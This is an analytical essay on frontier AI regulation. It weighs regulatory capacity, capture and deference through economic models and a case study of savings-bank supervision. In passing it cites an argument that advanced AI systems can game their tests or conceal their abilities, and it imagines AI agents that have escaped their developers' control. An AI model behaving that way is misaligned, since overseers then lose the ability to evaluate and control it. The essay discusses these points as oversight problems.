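# Does Technical Expertise Make Regulators of Frontier AI More Effective, or Only Change Who Captures Them?

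## What regulatory capacity, capture and deference mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The United States and the United Kingdom, among others, have set up offices of specialists to test these models and judge how dangerous they are. These offices reflect an old assumption that officials who understand a technology will regulate it better than those who do not.

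A regulator without specialists has to take companies' claims about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work on trust. But many of the people with first-hand knowledge of frontier models gained it at the companies that build them, and they may want to work there again. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article on law and new technology, describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek expertise from dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. Expertise could therefore make a regulator less dependent on industry, or it could give industry a new way to influence the regulator.

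In April 2026, the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to head its testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and dropped him almost at once. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. In the milder account given by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department settled on someone else while Burns was going through onboarding. If the Post is right, Burns was removed because of a job that had qualified him for the role, though the objection may have been to Anthropic in particular and not to industry ties in general.

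### What capacity consists of

Technical capacity is a regulator's ability to find out for itself what a technology does and to judge what companies say about it. This requires skilled staff, who are hard to recruit because government pay scales are fixed and hiring is slow. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless grants that the British and American institutes have, by most accounts, staffed themselves ably. This concession is somewhat more credible because the paper otherwise argues against government regulators.

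There is less agreement about what kind of skill regulators need. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) borrows a distinction from the sociologists Collins and Evans between interactional expertise, which lets an official hold a credible conversation with developers, and contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the developers' work. The paper argues that AI governance today relies on interactional expertise, and that this becomes less adequate as systems become harder to inspect.

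Staff also need test suites and enough computing power to run them on large models. Much of the most advanced testing will always take place inside the leading companies, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), so a regulator needs its own testing practice before it can audit theirs. Staff, test suites and computing power all cost money. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

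Regulators need access to the models as well as expertise, since experts can test only what companies hand over. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, a presidential order of June 2026 created a voluntary process in which developers submit models for up to 30 days of classified testing. Companies can stop taking part when it no longer suits them, whereas a legal requirement would make access dependable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists duties that a law could impose: companies would notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their physical and cyber security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud computing jobs, and share the results of safety tests. Only developers who accepted this oversight would be allowed to train potentially risky systems. A regulator with these powers would still need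 specialists to judge the information it received.

### Performance and independence

An agency can have all of this and still do little. Williams (2020), in *Beyond State Capacity*, describes capacity as hypothetical potential, which usually differs from what a bureaucracy actually does. The people in an agency have different incentives, and they answer to several political masters whose wishes are unclear and keep shifting. Williams concludes that researchers should look at actual performance wherever they can and be wary of treating capacity as a single quantity.

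Independence is a regulator's freedom to reach, publish and act on findings that companies or politicians dislike. In June 2026 a US senator wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). Such an order would leave the centre its staff, computers and access to models, but would stop the public from learning what the staff found. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics feared that findings might be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding,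 so an office may face a choice between capacity and independence.

### Measuring capacity in US agencies

Researchers long measured capacity by counting employees or by asking officials for their impressions. Bednar (2023), in *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021*, used personnel files instead: over 190 million of them, each covering one federal civilian employee in one year. Bednar picked out the occupations whose official descriptions mention making policy, such as "developing regulations", and computed five indicators for each agency in each year:

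- the share of policymaking staff with a college education (74 per cent on average)
- their average length of federal service (15.6 years)
- their average salary (about $116,000 in 2020 dollars)
- the share of the agency's whole workforce that holds policymaking jobs (about half)
- the number of policymaking staff, on a logarithmic scale

A statistical model combined these into 5,590 yearly scores for 261 agencies, ranging from −2.38 to 3.59 with an average of zero. Among major agencies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Securities and Exchange Commission score near the top, and the Department of Homeland Security scores lowest. Ranking them by number of policymaking staff almost reverses the order. To check the scores, Bednar compared them with how long agencies took to finish significant rules. At any given moment, an agency scoring one standard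 deviation above the average was 12 per cent more likely than an average one to complete a rule in progress.

Bednar then compared the scores with two measures of structural independence, which were how little say the president has over appointing and removing an agency's leaders and how little power the White House has to review its proposals. A one-standard-deviation increase in either was associated with an increase in capacity of more than a quarter of a standard deviation, after controlling for policy area, political leaning, the agency's age and the year. In theory, officials who can shape policy without interference have a reason to deepen their knowledge, and to stay in government when private firms would pay them more. Politicians can also reduce capacity. After the Bureau of Land Management announced in 2019 that its headquarters would move from Washington to a small city in Colorado,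 the headquarters lost 34 per cent of its employees with over 25 years of experience.

The finding on independence is only suggestive because it is a correlation. Pay is also one of the five components of the score, so an independent agency allowed to pay higher salaries would score higher even if its staff knew no more than staff elsewhere. An earlier study by Devins and Lewis, based on a survey of federal executives, found no distinguishable difference in skill between independent commissions and other agencies. Bednar acknowledges that surveys may measure teamwork and management better than personnel files do.

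The gaps in the scores matter more for AI. The scores measure the ability to make policy, and Bednar warns against using them to judge enforcement. Finishing a rule quickly does not show that the rule is good. A history degree counts the same as a computer science degree, and the scores leave out tools, computing power and access to models. A new AI office staffed with people straight from the laboratories would score badly on length of service, however well they knew the technology. Since none of the five indicators records where an official worked before, the scores cannot distinguish expertise developed in government from expertise that came from the regulated companies.

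### What counts as capture

Capture is industry influence that turns a rule or its enforcement away from the public interest. A decision counts as capture only if it leaves the public worse off and industry influence caused it. In information capture, industry exerts that influence by controlling the facts and analysis a regulator relies on.

The modern debate starts from a stronger claim, which the Chicago economist George Stigler made in *The theory of economic regulation* in 1971. He argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He expected an industry with political influence to usually seek the power to keep out new competitors rather than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk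 airline since its creation in 1938. He also examined American states' limits on truck weights in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and tighter where railways ran short hauls and so had most to fear from road competition. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but readers have associated it with the idea ever since. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives the sentence quoted above as the prime example.

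Stigler's method was to look at who gained from a regulation and to infer its purpose from that. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this can hardly fail to find capture, because every regulation shifts income and somebody always comes out ahead. They reserve the word for regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should then show three things:

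- an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could prove wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate industry action, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

An industry's approval of a rule does not by itself meet any of these conditions. The benefit may be a coincidence, a mistake by officials, or a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band, which suited existing stations, and later writers treated the decision as a classic case of capture. But a historical study summarised in Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* found essentially no evidence of capture. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision. Moss and Carpenter also cite Nolan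 McCarty's work on complex industries, where a regulator who sincerely pursues the public interest may still produce rules that favour business, because only business has the information. Formal models of capture address that problem in detail. Similarly, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US testing centre more money and support, but that request does not show that OpenAI controls the centre or expects to.

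Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that the stricter test will miss some real cases of capture. They think the industry's part is still hard to prove even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, perhaps the best American candidate. The requirement of intent matters especially for expert regulators, because officials can come to see the world as the industry does without anyone bribing or pressing them. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if firms set out to cause it. A former AI researcher who joins a regulator and carries over a laboratory's assumptions about which risks are serious would fall outside their definition, yet the public could lose just as much. For AI it therefore seems better to ask whether industry influence changed the outcome, and to treat intent as evidence that it did.

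Capture also varies in strength. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the regulation still leaves the public better off than no regulation would, and strong when it does not. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture is rare. In what they call corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss think this is now considerably more common than firms using regulation to shut out rivals.

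### Harmful rules, inaction and deference

A harmful rule is a binding rule that leaves the public worse off than no rule, because the regulator misunderstood the technology. For example, a legislature might ban all training above a fixed amount of computation. This could block a large weather-forecasting model while permitting a smaller one that is very good at breaking into computers. Actual thresholds have been milder. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a former US order that set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Both use computation as a proxy for capability, and that proxy can become outdated.

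Inaction is failing to make or enforce a rule that would have helped. An example is a government that hears AI agents have escaped their developers' control but doesn't require tests of the next ones. Deference is letting the regulated companies decide what a rule requires or whether they have met it. A law defers if it requires each AI company to write a safety plan but lets the company decide what the plan contains and whether it has followed it.

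A single case can involve both inaction and deference. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News. Relying on a voluntary pact is inaction if a binding rule would have helped, and leaving the companies to judge their own conduct is deference.

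An agency's behavior alone rarely reveals its cause. It may defer to a company because nobody on its staff can check the company's safety claims, or because officials who could check them have reasons not to. It may fail to act because it did not see a danger, because lobbyists persuaded it not to act, or because it has no legal power. Hiring experts helps when an agency lacks knowledge, but it doesn't add legal powers, and it could make matters worse if the experts sympathize with the companies or hope to work for them.

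### Why frontier AI is a hard case

Many industries know more than their regulators, but frontier AI combines this gap with other difficulties. A few companies train the leading models and hold most of the knowledge about them. *Law Proofing the Future* names concentrated resources, rapid innovation and an information gap between industry and regulator as the conditions that amplify capture, and frontier AI has all three. Expertise also becomes outdated quickly, so a regulator has to keep renewing its staff's knowledge, most easily from the companies. The companies, in turn, may not fully understand what they have built. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that forcing companies to disclose more cannot close the gap between what advanced systems can do and what their overseers can check, particularly once a system can game its tests or conceal its abilities. Some of the possible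 harm is also irreversible, since nobody can recall a stolen model once copies of it have spread. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* therefore calls for scrutiny to begin before training, when the regulator has to judge a model that does not yet exist and the most obvious source is the company's own forecasts.

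## What economic and political models predict

Economists and political scientists study capture and expertise with formal models, which are simplified games. The modeler specifies what each player wants and knows, then works out what happens if they all pursue their own aims and anticipate one another correctly. Researchers can use these models to identify which assumptions a conclusion depends on, though not to establish how real officials behave. This is useful here because the main models lead to conflicting conclusions about expert regulators.

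### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the models easier to compare. Suppose a rule can fall anywhere on a line from very lax to very strict, and one point on the line is best for the public. The harm to the public is the square of the distance between the actual rule and that point, so doubling the error quadruples the harm. Officials don't know at first where the best point is. Their initial uncertainty, σ², is the average squared error they would make with no expertise.

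When an agency writes its own rule, its staff may misjudge the technology, because their expertise removes only a share q of the initial uncertainty σ², leaving (1−q)σ². They may also favour industry and aim for a rule at a distance c from the best one. The expected loss is c² + (1−q)σ². If the agency defers to the companies, they choose a rule at a distance b from the best one, and the loss is b². If it does nothing, the loss is B², where B is greater than b.

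Suppose σ² is 4, b is 1 and B is 1.5. The public's loss is then 1 if the agency defers to the companies and 2.25 if it does nothing. If an unbiased agency writes its own rule, the loss is 4(1−q). When q is below about 0.44, the agency writes a rule that is worse than no rule. When q is between about 0.44 and 0.75, its rule is better than nothing, but the public would be better off if the agency left the content to the companies. The agency's own rule is the best of the three options only when q is above 0.75.

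| Option | Expertise (q) | Bias (c) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's rule, no expertise | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Inaction | – | – | 2.25 |
| Agency's rule, some expertise | 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Agency's rule, expert but biased | 0.9 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Deference | – | – | 1.00 |
| Agency's rule, expert and less biased | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Agency's rule, expert and unbiased | 0.9 | 0 | 0.40 |

Whether a biased expert agency is worth having depends on the alternative. At q = 0.9, a bias of 1 gives a loss of 1.4, which is worse than deference. Halving the bias reduces the loss to 0.65, which is better than deference, and the break-even bias is about 0.77. But even with a bias of 1, the expert agency does much better than inaction, and better than an unbiased agency that understands only half of the problem.

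The example favours deference because it assumes that the companies know exactly where the best point is. If their knowledge removed only 80 per cent of the uncertainty, the loss from deference would be 1.8, and an unbiased agency would do better with any q above 0.55. This matters for frontier AI because companies may not fully understand the systems they build.

The example leaves out three things. First, nobody in it lies, although real companies choose what to tell a regulator and may mislead it. Second, it has no rare catastrophes. It treats a rule that is too lax as no worse than one that is equally too strict, but a single disaster could outweigh every ordinary mistake. Third, it ignores political control. The agency's rule takes effect automatically, whereas in reality a president or legislature might block it.

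The example also assumes that a government can adjust expertise and bias independently. Most of the models below give reasons to doubt this.

### Officials who cannot carry out a law

Capacity can mean knowing what to do or being able to do it. Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance* models the ability to do it. A legislature proposes a law, a president can veto it, and an official carries it out. Each has a preferred policy, and all three know equally well which policies lead to which results. The law sets an upper and a lower limit on policy. The official aims for a particular policy but misses by a random amount, and a less capable official can miss by more. The politicians see only the policy that results. If it falls outside the limits, they may catch the breach and punish the official.

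Suppose an official prefers a policy that the law forbids. If the official can carry out policy precisely, moving towards that preference makes a breach much more likely, which is a strong reason to hold back. A clumsy official may well breach the law whatever they aim at, so moving towards their preference adds little to the risk. Low capacity therefore weakens the incentive even to try to comply. When penalties are fairly small, the furthest any law can move an official from their preferred policy is proportional to the expected penalty divided by the largest possible error. If that error doubles, the law can move the official only half as far.

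Huber and McCarty call this the compliance effect. They distinguish it from the simpler efficiency effect, in which badly run programmes are worth less to everyone. The compliance effect remains even when politicians only amend an existing programme, which would have the same errors with or without the new law. Either way, the legislature and the president find fewer laws that both prefer to the status quo. The laws they pass have to give a weak agency more discretion, because it would ignore tight instructions. So politicians should want officials to be capable even when they disagree with those officials. Their 2004 article, *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform*, adds that politicians with a weak bureaucracy can get stuck with it, because they have little incentive to reform it or the courts.

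As a rough check, Huber and McCarty compare American lawmaking before and after the civil service reform of 1883. In the decade before it, each Congress made about 240 changes to the federal code on average. By 1920, when merit rules covered 80 per cent of federal staff, the average was above 1,300. They rightly warn against treating this as hard evidence that the reform caused the increase, since the country and its economy changed greatly over the same period.

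For AI, the model suggests that a weak regulator can lead to inaction even before it makes any decisions, because legislators may not pass a law they expect to fail. But the model leaves out the possibility that officials may not know which policy would work, which is the most important problem in a technical field.

### Fields that only the companies understand

Nolan McCarty focused on that problem in his later work. His chapter *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013) begins with the debate after the 2007 financial crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up the large banks, while opponents of intervention thought this would be counterproductive. The Dodd-Frank Act took a middle course by leaving the structure of finance alone and giving agencies more capacity and power to monitor it. Governments are now trying a similar approach with AI.

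McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models a legislature deciding whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. McCarty finds that the more complex the field, the closer the outcome is to what the firm wants. In Agrell and Gautier's *A theory of soft capture* (2010), capture also arises from the firm's private information. A politician relies on a regulator to report what sort of firm is being regulated, which only the firm can observe directly.

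In McCarty's model, a firm also invests less in regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. For example, an AI company might develop a test that reveals dangerous abilities in its models. An agency that shares the company's aims would let it decide what to do with the results, while a stricter one might make the test a condition of release. A company that expects the stricter response has less reason to develop the test.

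An agency's knowledge depends partly on how much companies choose to find out, so reducing its bias can also reduce its expertise. In the worked example, the agency with q = 0.9 and c = 0.5 has a loss of 0.65. Removing its bias would cut the loss by 0.25, to 0.4, if q stayed the same. But if companies responded by investing less in information and q fell to 0.8, the loss would be 0.8, and the public would be worse off than with the biased agency.

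This result depends on the agency having no other way to learn. An agency with its own researchers, computers and access to models would lose less when a company stopped investing. McCarty's model is therefore best read as a prediction about agencies that fail to build independent expertise, and as an argument for building it where possible.

### Arguments that officials cannot follow

An official may also have the evidence but be unable to understand it. Hakenes and Schnabel (2013), in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, model this with a bank that wants to avoid strict regulation and a regulator who must decide whether to impose it. Only the bank knows whether it is good or bad. In their numerical example, half of all banks are good. A good bank has a 20 per cent chance of distress and a bad one an 80 per cent chance. Strict regulation costs society 4.4, and a crisis at a loosely regulated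 bank costs 10. Regulating an average bank loosely therefore has an expected cost of 5, so the regulator will be strict unless an argument persuades them that the bank is at least 60 per cent likely to be good.

Hakenes and Schnabel model a bank's search for arguments as drawing balls from an urn. Green balls are arguments for leniency and red balls are arguments for strictness, and a good bank's urn holds more green ones. Each draw costs money, but the bank can hide the red balls and keep drawing until it finds a green one, so a green ball alone is weak evidence that the bank is good. The evidence is stronger when usable arguments are hard to find, because bad banks then give up sooner. Each argument also has a complexity between 0 and 1, and a bank can produce only arguments it understands. The regulator makes usable arguments scarcer by rejecting those that are too simple.

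Hakenes and Schnabel then suppose that half of regulators understand every argument, while the rest understand only those with a complexity of up to 0.5. The bank understands arguments up to 0.7. If careers did not matter, a less sophisticated regulator would admit this limit and ask for simpler arguments. The same banks would then come forward, so in this model limited understanding alone would not make decisions worse.

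The harm starts when a regulator's future pay depends on seeming sophisticated, because an official who admits to not following an argument loses income. A bank can then present an argument that points towards strict regulation, provided it is too complex for a weaker official to recognise this. A sophisticated regulator would notice, but the weaker one approves the bank. As banks become more sophisticated, the share of good banks among those the weaker regulator approves falls from 60 per cent towards 50 per cent, which is the share among all banks. At 50 per cent, the official learns nothing from the arguments. On the same numbers, each approval costs society nearly 5, compared with 4.4 for strict regulation, so the public would be better off if this official refused to hear arguments.

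Hakenes and Schnabel suggest three remedies: simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to assets; pay high enough to attract experts as skilled as the banks' own; and protection for regulators against career pressure. For AI, a simple rule might require a fixed set of tests that any competent engineer could check, instead of a long safety argument written by the company. Simple rules also have drawbacks. A plain capital ratio, for example, ignores how risky a bank's assets are.

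The model also shows why a modest increase in expertise may not be enough, because the outcome depends on the gap between the regulator and the company. If an agency trains its staff while companies' arguments become harder at the same rate, officials will still approve things they do not understand. However, the official in the model cannot consult anyone, whereas an official in a real agency could pass a difficult argument to a colleague or an outside evaluator. Anonymous review would help more, because officials could then ask for help without embarrassment.

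### Why officials become experts

The models so far take officials' expertise as given. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why anyone in government would acquire it. Their model is a two-period game between a legislature and an official, who can make an effort to learn how circumstances will alter a policy's results. Officials are either "zealots", who care about those results, or "slackers", who care only about money. The legislature cannot tell which type it has hired. It also cannot pay a bonus for expertise, or punish the official for bad outcomes before the game ends. But it can decide how much discretion to give, meaning how far the official may move policy. By the second period, outside jobs pay more than government.

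In Gailmard and Patty's model, slackers never acquire expertise because they plan to leave and would gain nothing from it. Zealots acquire it only if they expect both to keep their jobs and to gain enough discretion to use what they know. Secure tenure gives them time to benefit from what they learn, and the benefit is that discretion. Without tenure and discretion, the legislature gets a bureaucracy of short-term staff who lack expertise.

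The drawback is that zealots use their discretion to move policy towards their own views. In the game, officials are both expert and neutral, the ideal behind civil service reform, only if they and legislators already want the same things. Oddly, if more of the potential recruits are zealots, each serving zealot has less reason to acquire expertise and stay, because a successor would probably do the work anyway.

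The bias need not favour industry. Gailmard and Patty cite research that found career officials in the late Reagan years were much more liberal than the Congress of Gailmard and Patty's own time. An AI testing office might likewise attract people who are unusually worried about AI, or unusually excited by it. In the worked example, either bias harms the public equally. A government that wants real experts may therefore have to decide which bias it can best tolerate.

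Gailmard and Patty assume that at least part of an official's expertise is worth more inside government than outside. This is realistic for knowledge of an agency's records and procedures, but less so for the ability to test frontier models, which AI companies also want. If training raised outside pay enough, slackers would train too, and then leave. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) extend the approach to pay and promotion, and conclude that the right personnel policies depend heavily on whether an agency's expertise has value in the private sector. An AI office with the secure jobs and modest pay of a traditional civil service might keep committed people but lose many of the rest soon after training them.

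### The prospect of an industry job

*Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) describes two ways in which the hope of an industry job can make a regulator work harder, whereas the usual worry about the revolving door is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them. An official who studies to become more employable in the industry may also become better at regulating it. And because the firm is unsure how able the official is, the official may regulate aggressively to demonstrate their skill.

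Officials could also put less effort into regulation if companies want skills or connections that are of little use in the agency, such as lobbying contacts, because acquiring them takes time away from regulatory work. Che's optimistic case fits an official who learns to test models for dangerous abilities, but not one who mainly builds relationships.

Che argues that a government could benefit from tolerating some collusion, meaning secret deals in which a firm rewards an official for keeping quiet. An official who hopes for such a deal has a reason to monitor more closely, since they must find something before they can offer to hide it. The deal sometimes falls through, and the government then learns what the official found. This is a weak basis for policy on dangerous technology, because the deals that succeed may hide the most serious discoveries.

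De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, are more pessimistic about regulators taking industry jobs, and in their model these jobs can encourage leniency without a secret agreement. In another version of the paper, they explain that when a company hires an official who was lenient with it, it publicly shows other regulators that it will reward leniency. Banning such hires would end this, but companies would lose the know-how of former regulators, and agencies might have to pay more, since some officials accept low pay in the hope of a lucrative job later. De Chiara and Schwarz find that a conditional limit, which depends on what the official reported about the firm, is usually more efficient than a blanket ban. A government might, for instance, let officials join a company only if they had reported problems there.

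*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) models regulators and utility managers who deal with each other repeatedly. When both serve fixed terms that end together, firms have little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and a revolving door can improve firms' performance if each side responds to the other's past behavior. One plausible reason is that a regulator who expects to work in the industry is less likely to seize the gains from its investments, the same fear that holds back self-regulation in McCarty's model. In Brezis's model, however, the revolving door produces too much "bureaucratic capital", the knowledge and connections that officials can sell when they leave, and lowers economic growth. Officials who profit from knowing complicated rules also have little reason to simplify them, although Hakenes and Schnabel recommend simpler rules as one remedy.

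### How a sceptical regulator gets better evidence

When companies produce the evidence about their own products, as they often do, an agency can be useful because it is hard to convince, even if it knows no more than anyone else. *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai 2013) models a political leader, an agency and a firm that wants approval. The firm decides how much research to do, and more research makes the result more accurate. The firm can withhold its results but cannot fake them. The leader and the agency understand evidence equally well, and differ only in how much accuracy they demand before approving.

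For example, suppose a new drug is equally likely to work or not. A legislature that thinks it one and a half times as important to keep out a bad drug as to admit a good one will approve the drug if it passes a test that is right 60 per cent of the time. An agency that thinks it three times as important will demand a test that is right 75 per cent of the time. If the legislature decides, the firm may do just enough research to reach 60 per cent. If the legislature hands the decision to the agency, the firm has to do better, and the legislature gets a more reliable decision than it could have obtained itself. But if the standard is too high, the firm gives up and does no research.

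Tai suggests that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works in this way. Congress could examine drug trials through its own expert staff, but it gains by leaving them to a more demanding agency. In this account, the benefit that people usually credit to the agency's expertise comes from its scepticism. The agency still needs enough expertise to judge the evidence and enough independence to refuse approval.

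A later model, in Tai (2016), *Regulatory capture and quality*, allows for capture by letting industry spend money to change an agency's preferences. Some of this spending only buys influence, but some also produces information that reduces uncertainty about policy. In this model, making officials immune to all industry influence is generally a mistake, because firms have less reason to produce information that can't sway the agency. The best agency can be won over by good information but starts out more opposed to the industry than the politicians are.

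In the worked example, an agency that leans against industry by 0.5 makes the public worse off by 0.25. The public still gains overall if the agency's scepticism leads companies to produce evidence that raises q by more than about 0.06. But Tai's argument requires an agency that can tell useful information from mere persuasion, and Hakenes and Schnabel show how a weak regulator might fail to do so.

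### Where the models disagree

The models conflict on how companies respond to a hostile regulator. McCarty's 2017 article implies that they learn less about the safety of their products, while Tai's 2013 model implies that they produce better evidence. One test would be to compare what companies spend on safety research before and after a sceptical official replaces a friendly one. The response probably depends largely on what happens to a company that fails to persuade the regulator. A drug company cannot sell its drug without giving the FDA convincing evidence. American testing of frontier AI models is voluntary, so McCarty's prediction seems to fit better, though a law requiring approval before release would bring AI closer to the conditions in which Tai's applies.

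The models also make conflicting predictions about careers. If Che is right about signalling, officials who hope to join a company should be at least as strict with it as their colleagues are, and companies should later hire the strict ones. If De Chiara and Schwarz are right, officials who later join a company should have been more lenient than their colleagues, especially towards the firm that hired them. Researchers can test these predictions using records of careers and enforcement. But a simple comparison could mislead, because able officials may both be stricter and find industry jobs more easily, whatever their motives.

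The models also differ on how much freedom lawmakers give an able agency. Huber and McCarty expect laws to become more detailed as capacity improves, because more capable officials can follow detailed instructions. Gailmard and Patty expect lawmakers to reward expertise with more discretion. Researchers could compare the laws written for one agency before and after a large change in its staff. They would need to measure skill in running programmes separately from knowledge of the subject, because the two pairs of authors mean different things by a capable official. Bednar's personnel scores do not separate the two.

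Finally, the models give different reasons why officials defer to companies. In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, officials fear looking ignorant, so those with secure careers should be willing to say that they do not understand a company's argument. If those officials still side with the company more often as the subject becomes more complex, McCarty's explanation, that they lack the facts, is more likely. Job security would reduce the fear, but only independent testing and access would supply the missing facts.

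## Experiments that changed inspectors' numbers or incentives

Regulators watch risky firms more closely than safe ones, so comparing closely watched firms with others can make oversight look useless or even harmful. To measure the effect of oversight, researchers need cases in which it changed for reasons unrelated to the firms. Some have found natural experiments, which are events outside researchers' control that change one group's circumstances and not another's. Others have persuaded a regulator to let them change its methods for a random set of firms. The studies below cover banks in the United States and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

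### Savings banks that lost their supervisors

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) studied American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which specialised in home loans. In the early 1980s, twelve regional bodies called Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. Examiners employed by a national board in Washington checked each thrift's accounts for technical breaches of the rules, but had no authority to question what its assets were worth. The regional banks' own supervisors judged the quality of loans and managers, and could press a thrift's directors to correct problems.

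The ninth district covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. In September 1983 its headquarters moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach by air. Texas had wanted the move since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress had blocked it until their influence declined. The move was hasty and the relocation packages were small, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Only two of the eleven who stayed were field agents. They split the district along the Red River and shared responsibility for almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled no more than three.

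The roughly 170 federally chartered thrifts in the ninth district still faced the same capital requirements and investment limits as thrifts elsewhere. But examinations per institution fell by 28 per cent in the year after the move, and many examinations were cut from several days to part of a day. A government order to cut staff at the end of 1983 made recruitment harder, and supervision took about two years to return to normal.

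Congress had recently let thrifts expand into commercial property loans, loans for land development and construction, and subsidiaries that could do things the thrifts themselves could not. Few thrift managers knew these markets. Kandrac and Schlusche measured these three investments as a share of each thrift's assets, and compared how that share changed in the ninth district and elsewhere. Before the move, the share had followed parallel trends in the two groups. Afterwards, it rose by an average of 3.3 to 5 percentage points more in the ninth district, depending on which local and financial differences the estimate controlled for. By the end of 1985 the gap had reached about 7 points. This was a large shift, since the average thrift in the district had held 9.8 per cent of its assets in these investments at the end of 1982. Thrifts had so little capital that even modest losses on the extra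 loans could have made many of them insolvent.

The unsupervised thrifts also grew 15 to 21 per cent more than others. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, which would have made them look safer to a regulator who read only their own reports. But the ratios improved only because the thrifts used more items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1 per cent of assets relative to other thrifts.

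The most obvious alternative explanation is the falling price of oil, on which the region depended. Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Neither state produced much oil, yet thrifts in Arkansas raised their share of risky assets by about 5 percentage points more than those in Missouri. The result also held in comparisons with five other oil-producing states, the adjacent Atlanta district, and 167 thrifts from across the country with similar sizes, ages and balance sheets. Texas had a reputation for reckless lending but did not differ from the rest of the ninth district.

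The most useful check was a placebo test on commercial banks, which could lend in the same property markets but were supervised by other agencies, so the move to Dallas should not have affected them. Kandrac and Schlusche matched each thrift with similar commercial banks in its district and found no statistically significant increase in the banks' risky lending. They describe the estimates for banks as three orders of magnitude smaller than those for thrifts, but this is probably a mistake about units. The margins of error for banks are hundreds of times narrower than those for thrifts, which suggests that the bank estimates are fractions of assets, not percentages. If so, the banks' risky share rose by 0.3 or 0.4 of a percentage point, about a tenth of the effect on thrifts.

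To estimate the effect on failures, Kandrac and Schlusche used thrifts in the other districts to work out how much each kind of risk raised the odds of failing. Applying those results to the ninth district, they estimated that the loss of supervision raised the odds by 30 per cent, or the probability by about 5 percentage points from a base of 26 per cent. They calculated that it caused roughly 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. These figures are much rougher than the finding on risk. Twenty-four is about 5 per cent of all the thrifts in the district, so they seem to have applied a result measured only at federally chartered thrifts to every thrift there.

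Each failure in the ninth district also cost the fund about 30 percentage points more, as a share of the thrift's assets, than similar failures elsewhere. Thrifts that failed there were about three times as likely to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they closed. This is a plain case of inaction, since the breaches were visible in the accounts but there was hardly anyone to act on them.

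At the start of 1986, the other eleven districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners to the ninth district for six weeks. Examinations that year more than tripled from 1985, enforcement actions rose by 76 per cent, and staff sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The gap in risky lending stopped widening as soon as the visitors arrived. The visitors had never dealt with these thrifts, so people with general training could apparently restrain firms they did not know. Falling oil prices may have helped by making property loans in Texas and Louisiana less attractive.

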